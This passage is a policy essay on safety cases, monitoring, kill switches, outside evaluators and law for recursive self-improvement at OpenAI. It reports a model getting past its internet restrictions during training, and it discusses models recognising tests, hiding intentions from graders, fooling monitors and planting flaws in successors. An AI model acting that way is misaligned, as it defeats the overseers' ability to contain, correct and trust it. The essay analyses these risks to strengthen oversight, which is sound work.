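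There is also evidence against OpenAI's willingness to develop AI responsibly. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails in which two employees warned executives about poor monitoring during tests, months before the attack on Hugging Face. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible, and the employees said the company added no security measures.

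In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the company's claims that they broke rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate, which is a good reason not to base much confidence on anyone's motives.

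OpenAI has improved its ability to stop its models. After a model in training got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, the company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since described a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so each project doesn't need its own off switch.

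Somebody still has to order the pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rules OpenAI announced in August. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. Even if the control takes only 35 seconds, a model could therefore keep acting for an hour before anyone used it.

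Off switches can also fail. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, cited a failed "kill switch" when he resigned. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thinks the company fixes problems only as they emerge, and he wants AI developers to learn from engineers in aviation and nuclear power.

### How a safety case is built

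Those industries use safety cases, which replace a general assurance with an argument that other people can challenge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes them for both companies' own decisions and regulation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines the aim as showing that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and should do so before seeing the results.

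A safety case begins with one claim about one activity in one setting. It divides that claim into smaller claims that together would make it true, and gives evidence for each. It also identifies anything that could defeat the argument even if the evidence is accurate, such as a model behaving well because it recognised a test. It ends with a list of later findings that would make the case invalid.

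Anthropic has published sketches of such arguments. Its researchers think a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible, so the most an argument could realistically establish is an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. They expect a full argument to run to hundreds of pages.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind the Hugging Face attack, published its own guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

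The technical part covers alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives examples. Developers should search the training tasks for shortcuts that reward cheating, and track how often a model recognises that it is being tested. They should attack their own sandboxes with models from the current training run, and store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, because the model might learn to hide its intentions.

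Organisational safeguards are just as important. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone who did not write the case for a training run must prepare a dissent report on any weaknesses in the argument, with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to it. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The leaders responsible for the run are judged on its safety in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to be careful even if they would prefer to hurry.

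Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all of them. He wants a company to treat an attempted violation as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. He is right about this, because a failed escape attempt still disproves any claim that the model wouldn't try.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model inside the company. This gap matters for RSI because if a model runs experiments for its successor, the guidelines cover the successor's training but not the first model's research. OpenAI partly closed the gap in November, when it described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release.

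### A safety case for one step

Suppose a company wants its best model to plan and run training experiments for its successor. The model may train small test models on a separate group of chips with no internet connection. It can't alter the successor itself. People read its reports and decide which changes to adopt. The company asks for permission to do this for 30 days.

The top claim might be that, over those 30 days, this arrangement has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm outside the company or leaving a serious undetected flaw in the successor. Four smaller claims support it.

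| Supporting claim | Evidence | Finding that halts the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment:** the model reports its results honestly and doesn't plant flaws | Tests with hidden chances to cheat; people repeat a random sample of its experiments | One confirmed attempt to conceal or falsify a result, even a failed one |
| **Containment:** the model can't reach outside systems or the successor | Outside experts and the company's strongest models try to break out | Any unexplained connection, or a newly found hole |
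| **Monitoring:** staff would notice a serious violation in time to stop it | Planted violations, replays of past incidents and surprise stop drills | An unanswered alert, a failed drill or a lower catch rate than the case assumes |
| **Human approval:** reviewers understand what they let through | Planted faulty proposals; reviewers explain each change in their own words | Reviewers miss too many planted faults, or proposals arrive faster than they can read them |

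Next, the company has to show that these claims add up to the promised limit. The model could cause harm by breaking out, which requires an attempt, a hole in the containment and a failure of monitoring. With invented chances of 5%, 2% and 10%, the risk is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

A flaw could also reach the successor through the approved results. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model introduces a serious flaw, on purpose or by accident. Monitoring misses it half the time, because it looks like ordinary research, and reviewers miss 20% of what remains:

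0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

The total is about five times the limit of 0.1%, so the case fails. Nearly all the risk comes from the flaw, but a company that has just had a breakout will probably spend most of its effort on containment. Before adopting a result, the company could have another team repeat every experiment using a model from a different developer. If this caught 90% of the remaining flaws, the total would fall to 0.06%, below the limit.

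But this calculation assumes the safeguards fail independently. A model clever enough to find a hole in the containment may also be good at fooling the monitors. If monitoring missed 80% of such breakouts instead of 10%, the total would rise to 0.13% and the case would fail again. The dissent report should identify ways the safeguards could fail together like this.

The evidence also needs to be strong enough for the numbers. If monitors catch every one of *n* planted violations, the company can be 95% confident that they miss no more than a fraction *m* of such violations once

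(1 − *m*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

To support the claim that monitors miss at most 10% of violations, a company has to plant 29 violations and the monitors have to catch them all. For 1% they have to catch 299 out of 299, and for 1 in 10,000 they have to catch about 30,000 without a miss. A company therefore can't establish a very small risk by testing one safeguard and has to combine several. The real miss rate could also be much higher than the tests suggest, because the planted violations include only tricks that somebody thought of.

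If a flaw gets through, the company has to be able to undo it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, such as data it generated or answers it graded. Tracing would be much harder after several model generations, once people and other models had built on that output.

This case covers one model, one month and small experiments. The company would need a new case to let the model change the successor directly, because humans would no longer approve the changes first.

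### Conditions that others propose

OpenAI's stated condition for a closed loop is much less specific. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes for OpenAI that the company should not pursue fully autonomous RSI "unless and until it can be done safely". Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes a further condition, that the decision must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. Hardly anyone would disagree with these statements, but neither includes a way to tell when developers have met the condition.

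OpenAI made a more testable proposal on 30 November. Altman and Brockman want industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. They want each developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models cross the next capability threshold. The first threshold would be about whether people can reliably monitor a model.

They suggest setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity would give every company the same kind of number, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes serious problems with it. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders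 can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. A company could therefore stay below a threshold on paper while making its models much better at research.

A limit on capability also doesn't account for what a company lets a model do. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true RSI, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Looking at configurations seems better to me, since the same model can be fairly safe in one and dangerous in another.

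The safeguards a developer needs could depend on what AI can change without a person's approval. A model that writes code for a person to review is doing routine work. If it can add to its successor's training data without review, the developer needs stronger safeguards. If it can also rewrite the tests its successor must pass, the developer loses its main way of noticing problems.

Pu and colleagues have a similar concern about systems that revise their own method of improvement, because a revision can invalidate earlier safety checks. They want evidence that the improvement is genuine, that the system still obeys its constraints, and that people can still understand and correct it. All of this evidence should come from a single system as it changes, so a company couldn't combine a capability result from one system with a safety result from another and claim to have shown both.

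They also recommend testing a revised method with paired continuations. A developer would start two copies from the same version and train them further on the same budget, one with the old method and the other with the new one. If only the second became less safe, the likely cause would be the new method rather than the further training itself.

At the FAR.AI meeting, the leader of Conitzer's working group wanted conditions for RSI that were specific, concrete and achievable. The members proposed many over two sessions and assumed that several would have to hold at once. Some were closer to research programmes, such as deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity.

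Conitzer would first want clarity about what recursive self-improvement might produce, and a safety case needs that too. The 30-day case meets this requirement fairly well, but nobody can yet say what the successors in a closed loop would be like after ten generations.

### Letting outsiders check

A safety case is of little use to the public if only the company reads it. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements to embed evaluators from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluators will get some of the resources that the company's own researchers use. Depending on the assessment, these include unfinished models, source code, training data and conversations with the people responsible.

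Six people from Apollo, an outside group, will spend four months inside OpenAI trying to find fault with four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A safety case needs supporting claims of this kind.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's promise in September of the same access that employees have. This matters because an employee can investigate something odd that nobody thought to include in an agreement. If a company has to approve each kind of access, evaluators can test its claims but may never find a problem it overlooked.

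The publication terms are better than an unrestricted right to censor. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

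Even honest redaction keeps readers from checking the reasoning for mistakes, as it did with METR's report on Anthropic. A second, independent group could examine the full evidence and publish whether it agrees, which would help a good deal without giving the evidence to competitors. The company could also release the redacted pages after a fixed delay, once its rivals had little to gain from them.

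Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they assess. Chan and colleagues compare embedded evaluators with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and with the federal office that supervises national banks. These inspectors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas OpenAI negotiated terms with its evaluators.

OpenAI has proposed a national system of private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replies that, with only about five leading developers, the government might assess them faster and more independently. It adds that the proposal depends on making companies liable for severe harm but states this only as a principle. Liability would give companies a reason to listen to assessors. It works less well for the worst outcomes, because a company can't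 pay more than it owns.

### What the law requires inside a company

California's SB 53 comes closest to covering recursive self-improvement. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send regular summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the public has no right to see them.

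The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. It mainly concerns models that companies put on the market and exempts earlier research and development, so it is unclear how far it applies to a model that a company keeps for its own research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both laws, applies its process to released models. It applies that process to internal models only "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight.

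New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Lehane encourages other states to adopt common safeguards and says OpenAI has supported the New York and California laws and Illinois's SB 315. By September 2026, California's legislature had also passed SB 813, which would set up a process for approving independent assessors, and AB 1405, which would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. The two bills would make outside checking more credible, but registration alone would not give auditors access to a company's unreleased models.

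Chan and colleagues find the reporting rules in California, New York and the EU's code of practice inadequate. They also want companies to report how they decide to widen a model's internal use, where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, and how people oversee it. Neither the California law nor the EU's requires a company to get outside approval before it lets a model work on its successor. So the company in the 30-day example could write an excellent safety case, find that the risk was five times its own limit, and still go ahead.

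### If no achievable conditions are enough

One person assigned to the FAR.AI working group declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list of conditions for recursive self-improvement. The others joined only after being assured that the organisers had not arranged the exercise to produce a particular answer. Their suspicion was sensible, since a group that must produce achievable conditions can easily leave out the most important ones because nobody knows how to achieve them.

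Altman and Brockman have conceded part of this objection. According to InfoCom, they think even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about listing the remaining risks one by one, since the list can't include those that nobody has imagined.

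I think the objection is currently correct for a closed loop, because it removes human approval, which was one of the four supports in the 30-day case. Repeated experiments and outside models could replace some of that protection. But over many generations the systems doing the checking would change too, and there is no evidence yet that their judgement would stay reliable.

The objection is much weaker against a limited step, because people can inspect small experiments, repeat them and throw away the results. Anyone who rejects even a limited step should say which supporting claim would fail, as the objector could in principle have done for the working group.

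Writing down conditions is useful even if nobody can meet them, because unmet conditions are a clear reason to wait. But a company under pressure may weaken them. Outsiders should therefore look at how often a company has refused permission under its own process, and whether it then changed the work or the standard.

### If strict conditions cost too much

The opposite objection is that strict conditions would delay cures and other benefits, or give the lead to someone less careful. Safety work does slow research, and not only through pauses. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's stricter monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

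That 20% is a modest burden. With a fixed budget, a company could run about 83% (1/1.2) as much AI research labour. If research speed rises with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumes, it would fall by about 9%, and a year's progress would take roughly 13 months. This estimate leaves out rebuilding insecure systems, which caused OpenAI significant delays. But a delay of weeks is worth accepting if monitoring prevents even one serious failure, and most of the benefits would still arrive.

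Conditions on automated research also needn't apply to other uses of AI. A model can help design a drug or repair software without permission to train its successor. People lose only the benefits that depend on a much better model, and only while the developer can't make its case.

The risk of losing the lead is more serious. InfoCom reports that OpenAI paused its most capable models without knowing whether its competitors had comparable standards. OpenAI proposes common standards so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027. But OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and a voluntary body can't bind a developer that refuses to join.

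Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who opposes a general slowdown, argues that an unsafe laboratory should shut down, and points out that companies already face civil and criminal liability. His approach would spare careful companies from waiting for careless ones. However, someone has to discover that a laboratory is unsafe before it causes harm, so the approach still needs inspectors and conditions.

Competition is a much better excuse for some omissions than for others. A company that waits three months for new alignment evidence could lose its lead, and it can reasonably ask for an agreement or a law before accepting a loss like that. But a company can't blame its rivals if it neglects to keep records that nobody can alter, commission a dissent report or practise an emergency stop, because these take very little time.

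Good security also helps a company keep its lead. Independent researchers told Frenkel and colleagues they had found flaws that would have let them see OpenAI's internal code. If a developer leaves such flaws unfixed to save time, the less careful rival it was trying to beat may steal its work.
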